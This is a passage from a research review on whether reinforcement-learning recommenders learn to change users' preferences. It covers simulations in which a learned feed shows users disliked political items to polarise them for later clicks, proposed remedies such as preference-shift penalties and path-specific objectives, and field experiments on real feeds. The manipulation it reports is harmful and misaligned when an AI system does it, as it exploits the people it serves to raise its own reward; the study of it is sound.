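| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
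| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Tampering is possible because each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, her chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random number between 1.01 and 1.10 (1.055 on average). Left-wing items have the same effect on a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing items. The other chances never change, and no chance can exceed 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans added this cap because they thought it unrealistic for a user to click on everything from her own side.

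The recommender is not told which type of user it has. Its only inputs are six counts, the number of items shown and the number clicked for each of three sources. It learns by Q-learning, this time estimating each action's total future reward, not just its immediate reward. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so over 30 steps a later click counts almost as much as an immediate one.

Large platforms would use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the older tabular kind, which stores a separate estimate for every situation, because it is proven to approach the best possible policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even though tampering earned more reward. The researchers then tested the trained recommender 10,000 times on each type of user.

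With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing items, apparently to find out what kind of user it had.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing items, which these users rarely click on.
3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing items, which the users were now more likely to click on than at the start.

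With right-wing users it did the reverse. The recommender chose whichever side the user disliked, which is good evidence that the middle phase was more than further testing. The pattern also appeared with four types of user that were absent from its training, including an extreme left-winger (50%, 5%, 5%) and one who liked both wings better than the centre (35%, 5%, 20%). When Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender several times, it learned nearly the same policy each time.

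Unlike with other users, the recommender had no polarising phase with centrists. It showed them a mixture of items roughly in proportion to their starting preferences, because under the simulation's rule, opposing content has no effect on a user who has no side.

### When an unwanted item pays for itself

The learned policy has this shape because showing the strong-left user a right-wing item can gain more clicks later than it loses at first. Showing her that item instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If the item multiplies her 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items by 1.1, the top of the range, the chance rises to 44%, and each later left-wing item earns an extra 0.04 expected clicks. Since 0.3 ÷ 0.04 = 7.5, the feed recovers its loss after eight left-wing items.

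The average multiplier of 1.055 gives a gain of only 0.022 clicks per later item, so the feed needs 14 later items to break even. At 1.01 it would need 75, more than the session contains. As the user becomes more polarised, each further right-wing item adds more later clicks but also loses more immediate ones, because she has become more likely to click the left-wing item it replaces. Once her chance of clicking has reached 58%, the feed needs 16 later items to break even. A right-wing item is therefore worth showing only in about the first half of the session, and the learned policy stopped showing them at about the halfway point.

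If the recommender started with the information that this user was strongly left-wing, it could get more clicks by tampering. Ten right-wing items followed by 20 left-wing ones would get about 14.6 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing items throughout. But the actual recommender first has to identify the user's politics. If that takes eight items, none of them right-wing, 22 items remain. Seven right-wing items followed by 15 left-wing ones would then get about 9.4 clicks, compared with 8.8 for 22 left-wing items. On these assumptions, tampering gains about half a click per session.

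Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then always picks the source with the best average so far. The baseline earned about as many clicks as the learned policy.

They regard this as a reason for more concern, since the learner repeatedly converged on the tampering policy although it could have got about as much reward without it. One could equally say that a company would lose very little by forbidding tampering. Both readings are reasonable, but the baseline isn't a clean comparison because it also polarises users, though by accident, and benefits from doing so. About three of its ten random items come from the side the user opposes, and those three would raise a strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items from 40% to about 47%.

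### How much of the result was in the rules

Like Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the effect on users into the rules, so their simulation is not evidence that the effect exists. They based it on a 2018 experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. That experiment was about people's attitudes, and Kasirzadeh and Evans added the assumptions that polarised people click more on their own side's posts, that the effect is permanent, and that a single post produces it. In the simulation, ten opposing posts raise a user's chance of clicking by about 70%, which is an implausibly large effect for posts that the user mostly ignored.

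Tampering needs a smaller effect to increase total clicks when the user goes on to see more items. In a session of 30 items, even a right-wing item in first place makes up for the clicks it loses only if it raises later left-wing clicks by at least 2.6%. If the effect lasted for 1,000 later items, an increase of less than 0.1% would be enough. Real feeds show people thousands of items, so a much weaker effect could still make tampering worthwhile, though a learner would also have far more trouble detecting it.

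The choice of algorithm is weaker support than it seems. The proof that tabular Q-learning approaches the best policy assumes that the learner's record contains everything that affects what happens next. The record in the Alice and Bob example doesn't, and neither does the one in the simulation, which hides the user's opinions from the learner. The proof also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every combination of the six counts, and there are about 1.9 million combinations. The centrist results suggest that the learner had not found the best policy, since showing centrists items in proportion to their preferences gets 0.3 clicks per item, while showing them only centrist items gets 0.4.

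The main finding still holds: a standard learning algorithm, with no instruction to influence anyone, learned to give up clicks now to change a user and collect more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests had shown something similar with abstract numbers, but here the learner used what it observed of each user to decide which way to shift their views. The system did act on the incentive to tamper, though only in a simulation where that incentive was certain to exist. The experiment lacked a control run of the same learner with γ set to 0, which makes it value only immediate clicks. If the middle phase was for tampering, that learner should never show a left-wing user seven right-wing items in a row.

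### A simulation with other rules

A second simulation gives some idea of how much the results depend on the simulated environment. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by the paper, gives users opinions on a continuous scale from far left to far right. Items close to a user's opinion pull it towards them, while distant items push it away. Users who get too many items they don't click on may leave, and if the feed recommends at random, all users leave within about 80 items. The feed uses deep Q-learning to learn which of seven kinds of content to recommend.

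Sparr trained one recommender to maximise clicks, with a penalty for losing the user, and tested it on 1,000 simulated people. It moved their opinions only slightly on average. It gathered people into one cluster on the left and another on the right, which widened the average gap between them. But on the whole it avoided far-left and far-right content, and fewer people ended up with extreme views.

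The difference probably comes from how the simulations model clicks. In Sparr's simulation, the chance of a click depends on how open-minded the user is and how far the item lies from her opinion, not on how extreme that opinion is. A centrist shown centrist content is as likely to click as an equally open-minded radical shown radical content, so the feed gains little by turning one into the other. In the earlier simulation, polarised users click more. The two simulations also differ in other ways, including users' freedom to leave, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

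Sparr's learners could shift users' views when doing so earned more reward. He trained another recommender that was rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right items. It learned to start with mild content that matched the user's views, which in this simulation makes the user easier to influence, and then switch to extreme content. Most users ended up at one extreme or the other, although nearly half of the centrists quit first. A recommender rewarded only for clicks on moderate content drew users towards the middle instead.

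### What Kasirzadeh and Evans concede

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted. They accept that it shows an RL recommender *can* exploit user tampering but is less helpful for understanding how tampering would look on a real platform. They call for simulations with longer sessions, non-political content, users whose opinions also change for reasons outside the feed, and effects closer to those measured in real people. They would also like to see deep Q-learning produce the same result. They had criticized Krueger and colleagues for using learners unlike those in current recommenders. Their own simulation has the same weakness, although their diagram is modelled on current RL designs.

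Their conclusion became milder between versions. In 2021 they thought it unlikely that anyone could build a recommender that was commercially viable, safe and based entirely on RL. The published paper instead urges "significant caution" until developers find workable designs that protect against tampering.

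## Can a recommender be built that does not try to change what people want?

The simplest remedy for user tampering is myopic training, which gives a feed no direct reward for changing its users. This method doesn't require a model of users' minds or a theory of which changes are bad. But a feed trained this way can still change people, and it loses some of the benefits of planning ahead.

### What a short horizon leaves in place

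The myopic oracle that Jiang and colleagues simulated pushed users' interests to extremes as a side effect. Harmful influence can also increase immediate reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait. A misleading headline brings more reward today but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed, which reduces later reward. A myopic learner picks the headline, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

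Changing the horizon, the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward, can therefore remove one reason to influence people and create another. In one of the paper's constructed cases, a system earns 1 point per step if it leaves its user alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon (steps) | Total if left alone | Total if influenced |
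|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The recommender gains from influencing what users want only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 steps would therefore create the incentive, but lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it.

If influencing a user brings a lasting increase in reward, however, a long enough horizon always favours it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified system in which a user can change once, permanently. If the changed user yields more reward per step, on average, than the unchanged user ever could, then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough. The gardening example fits this case, because the man watches for longer once he likes political clips.

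It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a company trains a model to predict how many minutes a user will watch over the next month after seeing a given video. The feed shows the video with the highest prediction, and the company repeatedly retrains the model on what happened. Each choice involves only one comparison, but the predictions include the later effects of each video. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle ends in the same behaviour as full RL. Real systems may not match this result, because their predictions are rough, users change for other reasons, and filters and re-ranking alter what people see.

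A company could therefore truthfully say that its feed makes one decision at a time, even if retraining rewards it for effects a month later. To make the feed myopic, the company would also have to choose a short-term measure, such as the next click, and accept the resulting clickbait.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a remedy that allows a recommender to be optimized for long-term results. Before anyone uses a new recommender, they predict how it would change people's preferences, and they train it with a penalty for changes that nobody has marked as safe.

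They represent a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and each item as another list, *x*. The item's value to the person is the dot product *x*·*u*ₜ. In their simulation, both are directions on a circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A real company never observes *u*ₜ. It has records only of what it showed people and what they chose. The method uses those records as follows:

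1. A neural network reads a person's history and estimates her current preferences.
2. A choice model, which is an assumed formula for how preferences lead to choices, turns the estimate into a prediction of what she will pick next. Training corrects the network when the prediction is wrong.
3. To test a new recommender, the company lets it choose what to show, draws a simulated choice from the network's prediction, and adds both to the history. Repeating this many times shows where the recommender would take people's preferences.

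Another version of the network works backwards to estimate what people wanted when they first joined. The old feed may already have changed existing users, and a forecast that started from today would miss that change.

You can't tell from a forecast which changes in preferences are bad. The team named two "safe" paths that they somewhat trusted, rather than trying to define bad changes. On one, preferences stay where they started. The other is the "natural" path that preferences would take if the person used a feed that chose items at random. Ideally, this would be the path of someone who could look at everything available and fully control how her tastes developed. A random feed is a crude substitute, but it doesn't select items for any purpose.

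The penalty is the gap between what the chosen items are worth to the person as she is now and what they would be worth to her on a safe path. Subtracting the penalties from engagement and rearranging gives an objective of this form:

Σ E[ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ + ν₁(*x*ₜ·*u*₀) + ν₂(*x*ₜ·*n*ₜ) ]

Here *x*ₜ is the item the person chooses, *u*ₜ her preferences under the new recommender, *u*₀ her starting preferences, and *n*ₜ her preferences on the natural path. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ were both 1 in the experiments. The formula scores each item using all three sets of preferences.

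Suppose a woman's preferences start at 130° on the circle and would drift to 80° under a random feed. A recommender moves them to 270° and then shows her items there. Each item is worth 1 to her now, −0.77 to the person she was and −0.98 to the person she would have become, a total of −0.75. If the recommender had left her preferences at 130° and shown her items there, the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64. Ordinary engagement is 1 in both cases.

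### What the penalty did in simulation

The team tested the method on simulated users whose preferences started near 130°. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to how common it is in the feed multiplied by e^(β*x*·*u*), where β sets how consistently the user follows their preferences. The team gave β two peaks, 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near 270° choose most predictably, so a feed can get the most engagement from them. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The team acknowledges that it therefore built in an incentive to change users' preferences.

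With a random feed, preferences drifted towards 80°. The RL recommender concentrated them around the other peak, and the myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The table gives the total value of the chosen items according to each version of the user, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
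|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL earned the most engagement, but the items it served had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. Adding the penalty led it to serve items that suited all three versions of the user fairly well. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, though the paper describes it as slight. A company that compared the two feeds in an A/B test would probably keep the one without the penalty.

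The high sum for penalised RL is weak evidence that the feed is better for people, because the team trained the system to maximise that sum. Plots of users' preferences are more informative, and they show that preferences under penalised RL stayed closer to the starting and natural paths.

For those results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. The team also trained recommenders using only the learned user model. The penalty still worked, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But when the team used the learned model to evaluate the same two recommenders, it estimated 15.15 with the penalty and 7.17 without it. The model ranked them correctly but more than doubled the score of the one that changed people more. Overestimating that score is dangerous because a company would use the model to decide whether a feed was safe to release.

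The method also depends on the choice model. Suppose someone picks football over cooking about 7.4 times as often when both are equally common. She may have a mild preference that she follows consistently (a gap in value of 0.5, with β at 4) or a strong one that she follows erratically (a gap of 2, with β at 1). Both give a ratio of e², or about 7.4, so the same choices can lead to different inferred preferences and different penalties, depending on β.

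When the team gave the method a moderately wrong β, its estimates remained close to the best possible, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, which a company could notice. That check fails if two models predict choices equally well but imply different preferences. The formula also treats departures from a person's preferences as random, but people can depart from them in a predictable direction, as when they finish a bowl of crisps they didn't want.

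### Scoring a feed as if it had changed nobody

Farquhar and colleagues remove the reward for changing people instead of penalising the change. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it on purpose. People's preferences are their main example. Their path-specific objective scores an action by its effects on everything else, while holding the delicate part at what it would have been after some default action:

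Score of *a* = E[ *U* after *a*, with *Z* as it would be after the default action ]

where *U* is the total reward and *Z* is the delicate part.

They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. A feed trained like this could respond to a user's new interest in opera, but would earn nothing for having caused it.

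In the gardening example, political clips therefore score 18 minutes over three visits instead of 36, which is less than gardening's 30. The company gives up the 6 extra minutes it would have gained by changing what the man wants.

But suppose his original tastes would have kept him watching political clips for 11 minutes a visit. Politics then scores 33 against 30, so the feed shows it, and his tastes change just as much as before. The path-specific objective removes the incentive to change his tastes but doesn't prevent them from changing.

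Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, *stability*, under which influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are exposed to influences from many directions. But stability could fail, they say, if the content that most interests someone, given their present view of the world, also radicalises them. Finding one such case is enough to show that a system is unstable, but nobody has a general way to show that a system is stable.

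Designers must also choose how to set the default preferences. They can freeze preferences at their current values, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or simulate how they would change under a feed the designers trust. In the simulated news feed that Farquhar and colleagues rebuilt, all three reduced drift by similar amounts and added less than 15% to training time. The trusted feed, which in this test chose articles at random, did slightly better.

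Applying this to a real platform would be harder. A company can't run an A/B test that shows a user clips that change his tastes while keeping his tastes unchanged, so it needs a simulation of its users. It must also decide which of their traits to treat as delicate. In the rebuilt feed, the researchers protected users' interests but let the recommenders earn reward by building loyalty, because they considered it fair for a good service to win people's loyalty.

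The 2022 penalty, by contrast, leaves the incentive to change users in place, because its objective still includes engagement from changed users, and uses two other terms to counteract it. Those terms also penalize the recommender for following a change that the feed did not cause. If a friend gets someone interested in opera, for example, recommending opera still scores poorly under her starting preferences. The path-specific objective need not have this drawback, but it does not address side effects.

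Designers can thus build a recommender that gains nothing by changing its users' preferences, at least in simulation. Both remedies assume that the preferences a person started with, or would have had without the feed, should take priority over those she has now. Whether designers should build such a recommender depends on whether that assumption is justified.

### When two versions of one person disagree

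Carroll and colleagues (2024) address this question with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for RL, has a single reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states, Θ. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects a person's judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each one has its own reward function:

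⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩

*S* is the set of outside states and *A* is the set of actions. The transition rule *T* gives the probability of each new outside state and each new cognitive state after an action. The reward function *R*_θ depends on the cognitive state θ, so the same event can be good according to one cognitive state and bad according to another. The paper calls a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

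In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score each step like this:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. In that state, he scores being left alone throughout at 30 and seeing conspiracy theories throughout at −300. As a believer, he scores them at −300 and 300. If the system instead adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, being left alone scores 30, and conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An engagement-driven RL feed would turn Bob into a believer because it adds up reactions this way, with each click reflecting the user's preferences at that moment.

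Most people will side with natural Bob. But the paper uses the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch with her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudge, while energised Diana welcomes it and wants to be nudged whenever she is tired. Many people will side with the changed self in this case. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no general formula applied to these numbers can give priority to natural Bob's preferences in one and energised Diana's in the other.

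### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each a rule for deciding which version of a person should judge a system's actions.

| Notion | How it judges an action | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at that moment | Shows Bob conspiracy theories if the system acts at least three times |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Shows them even if the system acts only once |
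| Initial reward | By the preferences the person started with | If Bob starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't improve on how people would have developed anyway, and can still push them into changes they regret |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
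| Myopic reward | By current preferences, for one step only | Chooses clickbait, and keeps a believer supplied |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers select | The designers must decide which is right |
| ParetoUD | By every version of the person, each with a veto | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to manipulate, because Bob's original preferences don't count. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to training language models on ratings that people give after reading an answer.

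A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change those preferences. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he is a poet, he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 to him. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. So does one that uses natural shifts reward, since without the system he would have kept his ambition. Carroll and colleagues place both the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives close to natural shifts reward, so they may have the same problem.

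Real-time reward can favor influencing a person who would rather be left alone both before and after the influence. Carroll and colleagues use such a case to answer defenders of real-time reward, who could say that Bob's later enjoyment is real and should count. Before being influenced, the person in their example gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Afterward, the person gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher because the changed person gives higher scores, and adding those scores up assumes that a point means the same before and after the change.

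A defender could also say that Bob's −100 is too small, because if he dreads years as a believer, his objection should grow with the number of years. But believing Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the two would keep escalating their scores forever.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if every version of the person scores it at least as high as doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the designers choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest. The system can still influence people in some cases. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory 110 points lower than being left alone,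 so only inaction passes for Bob.

It isn't obvious what inaction would mean for a feed. It could be a blank screen, the latest posts or a random selection, and each would affect people differently. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The natural shifts reward needs a similar baseline, and so does the 2022 penalty, which uses a random feed. Farquhar and colleagues also have to make this choice when they pick a default action.

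More data would not fix these failures, because the paper already assumes that designers know every version's preferences and exactly how each action changes them, which is far more than any platform knows. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each notion can fail, not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without having settled these questions.

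### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Later work has looked for the missing information in how a change comes about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which designers might want to ignore. For example, a change is legitimate if someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, but illegitimate if the answers changed because the person stopped weighing all the information in front of them. The paper argues that ignoring legitimate changes would reduce people's trust in the system.

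This helps explain why Bob and Diana seem different although their numbers are the same. But the distinction would be hard to apply to a feed. From its records, the platform can tell that someone who used to skip political videos now watches them, but not whether she has thought about politics or the feed has worn her down. A test for deliberation also wouldn't be enough to draw the distinction, since Diana may do no reasoning between the couch and the gym.

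*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises two common ways of treating preferences as fixed. Developers may choose a set of values once and keep aiming at it, or they may personalise a system to target whatever preferences it currently infers for each user, as recommenders mostly do. Frequent updates keep that target current, but if the feed has changed what a user wants, the updated system will target the changed preferences. The paper cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran (2026) to redefine alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

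*Constructive Alignment* (2026) responds directly to ParetoUD. It argues that requiring every version of a person to approve makes alignment trivial, because often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Designers therefore need some account of which preference changes are good, and the paper proposes that a system's objective include how people's judgments develop. The diagnosis is reasonable, but the proposal gives designers more responsibility than the 2022 penalty did, because a company that follows it must take a position on how its users ought to change.

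Users could take that position themselves by stating their meta-preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that a DR-MDP can express these only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another. Diana could then approve the nudge in advance, and Bob could refuse the conspiracy theories. But a platform would have to ask them early, because once Bob believes the theories, he may be glad the feed showed them to him.

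## Have real recommenders changed what people want?

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell goes well beyond the simulations and makes a claim about feeds that people already use. He says the solution for an algorithm that maximises clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show users what they like to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithm therefore pushes users towards extremes. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In the longer quotation in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he allows that "die-hard centrists" might also have articles they reliably click on.

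The argument has four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The algorithm counts later rewards | The training objective, and how far ahead it looks |
| Extreme users bring in more clicks | Click records for the same people before and after their views changed |
| Feeds can make people that extreme | Experiments that assign people to different feeds at random |
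| The algorithm found this out | A comparison with the same algorithm trained without this benefit |

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the first three steps into their simulation and tested only the last. For real platforms, all four need evidence.

### How far ahead real systems look

In 2018, Facebook disclosed an RL system that counts later rewards when deciding whether to send a notification to someone's phone (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, *Horizon*). The older system added up weighted probabilities of clicks and other responses, much as a feed's ranking formula does, and missed effects that appeared long after the decision. The RL system estimates the total future reward from sending each notification and from dropping it, and sends it if the first estimate is far enough above the second. Activity on Facebook earns reward, and each notification carries a small penalty.

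Engineers retrained the system every day on the behaviour of people who had received its notifications. They also adjusted the threshold to send about as many notifications as the old system had, so the rise in activity that followed probably didn't come from a higher volume. A similar system for people who run Facebook pages trained on several weeks of data. It learned to pick out those who would stay active if Facebook kept notifying them, and it raised daily, weekly and monthly activity.

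Horizon also includes a check that engineers can run before training. It looks for a recorded fact about the user that the system's actions change and that in turn predicts reward. If there is none, a bandit is enough. A problem that passes therefore contains a chain from the system's action, through the user's state, to the reward, like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram. But the user's state could be as mundane as how many notifications the person has had that day. These systems decide when to interrupt people, not which political posts to show them, so they are more likely to build a habit than to change an opinion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls Horizon the clearest public account of the machinery such a system needs.

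In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues described a recommender that YouTube trained to choose videos using REINFORCE, the basic RL method that Krueger and colleagues used in their prisoner's dilemma. The recommender learns from records of what an older system showed people, so it has to correct for that system's choices. If the old system showed a video 10% of the time in some situation and the new one would show it 20% of the time, the recorded result counts double. In live tests, the recommender added up reward over four to ten hours. That covers an evening's viewing, but a system with this horizon isn't rewarded for changing someone's politics if the change only increases reward months later. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the same method and also adds up reward within a session.

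Planning within a session clearly increases engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform, which compared an RL recommender with one that picked the item with the highest immediate reward. The RL recommender increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of views lasting at least ten seconds by 15.81%. These gains don't show that it changed anyone's tastes, since it could have achieved them just by varying the videos so that people didn't get bored.

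Some companies now aim for results that arrive days or weeks later. At Pinterest, where people save pictures called Pins, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether someone will come back to a saved Pin on the same day or within a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, the model raised clicks on revisited Pins by 0.95% to 1.42%. A later Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), describes training on rewards from later in a user's visit and judging the results partly by how many people are active each day, week and month. Both methods raise Russell's worry even if they aren't full RL, because Carroll and colleagues showed that repeatedly retraining a model on predictions of later engagement can lead to the same behaviour.

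The system with the longest horizon comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that aims to maximise the value of the relationship between a viewer and a video maker for as long as it lasts. Over four months on the company's live-streaming feed, where viewers send paid gifts, the system raised revenue by 38.64%. On the short-video feed it raised weekly retention by only 0.021%, but the paper calls even 0.02% highly significant at that scale.

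A company that can detect gains that small can also select for them. Its managers may then play the role that the outer loop played in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, even if no model in the feed plans ahead.

So some deployed recommenders do count later rewards, mostly over hours or days. But researchers have studied political attitudes mainly on Facebook and X, and neither company's disclosures show that its feed does this, which is a problem for Russell's argument. Facebook's disclosure is about notifications, and X's published score counts only the reader's response to one post.

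### Are extreme users worth more?

Russell's argument depends on predictable users being profitable, but someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and gives a feed no clicks to maximise. Suppose a committed partisan clicks on 30% of the posts from her own side and almost nothing else, while a moderate clicks on 30% of posts about cycling, local news and a dozen other subjects. The partisan's tastes are simpler to learn. But once the feed has learned both sets of tastes, it gets the same number of clicks from each user, and would gain none by turning one into the other. Sparr's simulation had this property, and its click-maximising recommender mostly avoided extreme content.

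A proper test of this step would compare how many clicks a feed gets from the same people before and after their views become more extreme. Only the platforms have the records to do this. The public evidence is mixed, and it covers extreme content rather than extreme users. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts. But political posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices got no more engagement than milder political posts.

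One-sided recommendations don't reliably hold people's attention either. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and varied how slanted its recommendations were. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner when the recommendations were slanted. Both effects are large relative to the average visit of 23 minutes.

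### What changed when researchers changed the feed

The best evidence on whether feeds can change people comes from six sets of experiments, including the two just mentioned. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down or up in people's X feeds.

Two more experiments came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed posts in date order. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further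 down people's Facebook feeds.

The two newest studies ran without the platforms' help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once.

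| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: feeds in date order | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan: a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Liu: slanted video recommendations | 8,883 in four experiments | About 23 minutes | Mostly none; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
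| Piccardi: hostile posts moved down or up | 1,256 | 7 days, after a 3-day baseline | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Gauthier: X's algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | On: 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; off: none |
| Stray: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarisation down 0.03 standard deviations |

Degrees here are points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100. Polarisation means affective polarisation, which is how much more hostile people feel towards the other party than towards their own.

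Russell's claim is about preferences, meaning what people would choose from the same options. Experiments like these can also change what people see (exposure), what they think (attitudes) and what they do routinely (habits).

What people see is easy to change. Nyhan and colleagues cut the share that came from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. Sources on the other side made up less than half of the difference, and politically mixed sources made up the rest. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed showed people 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

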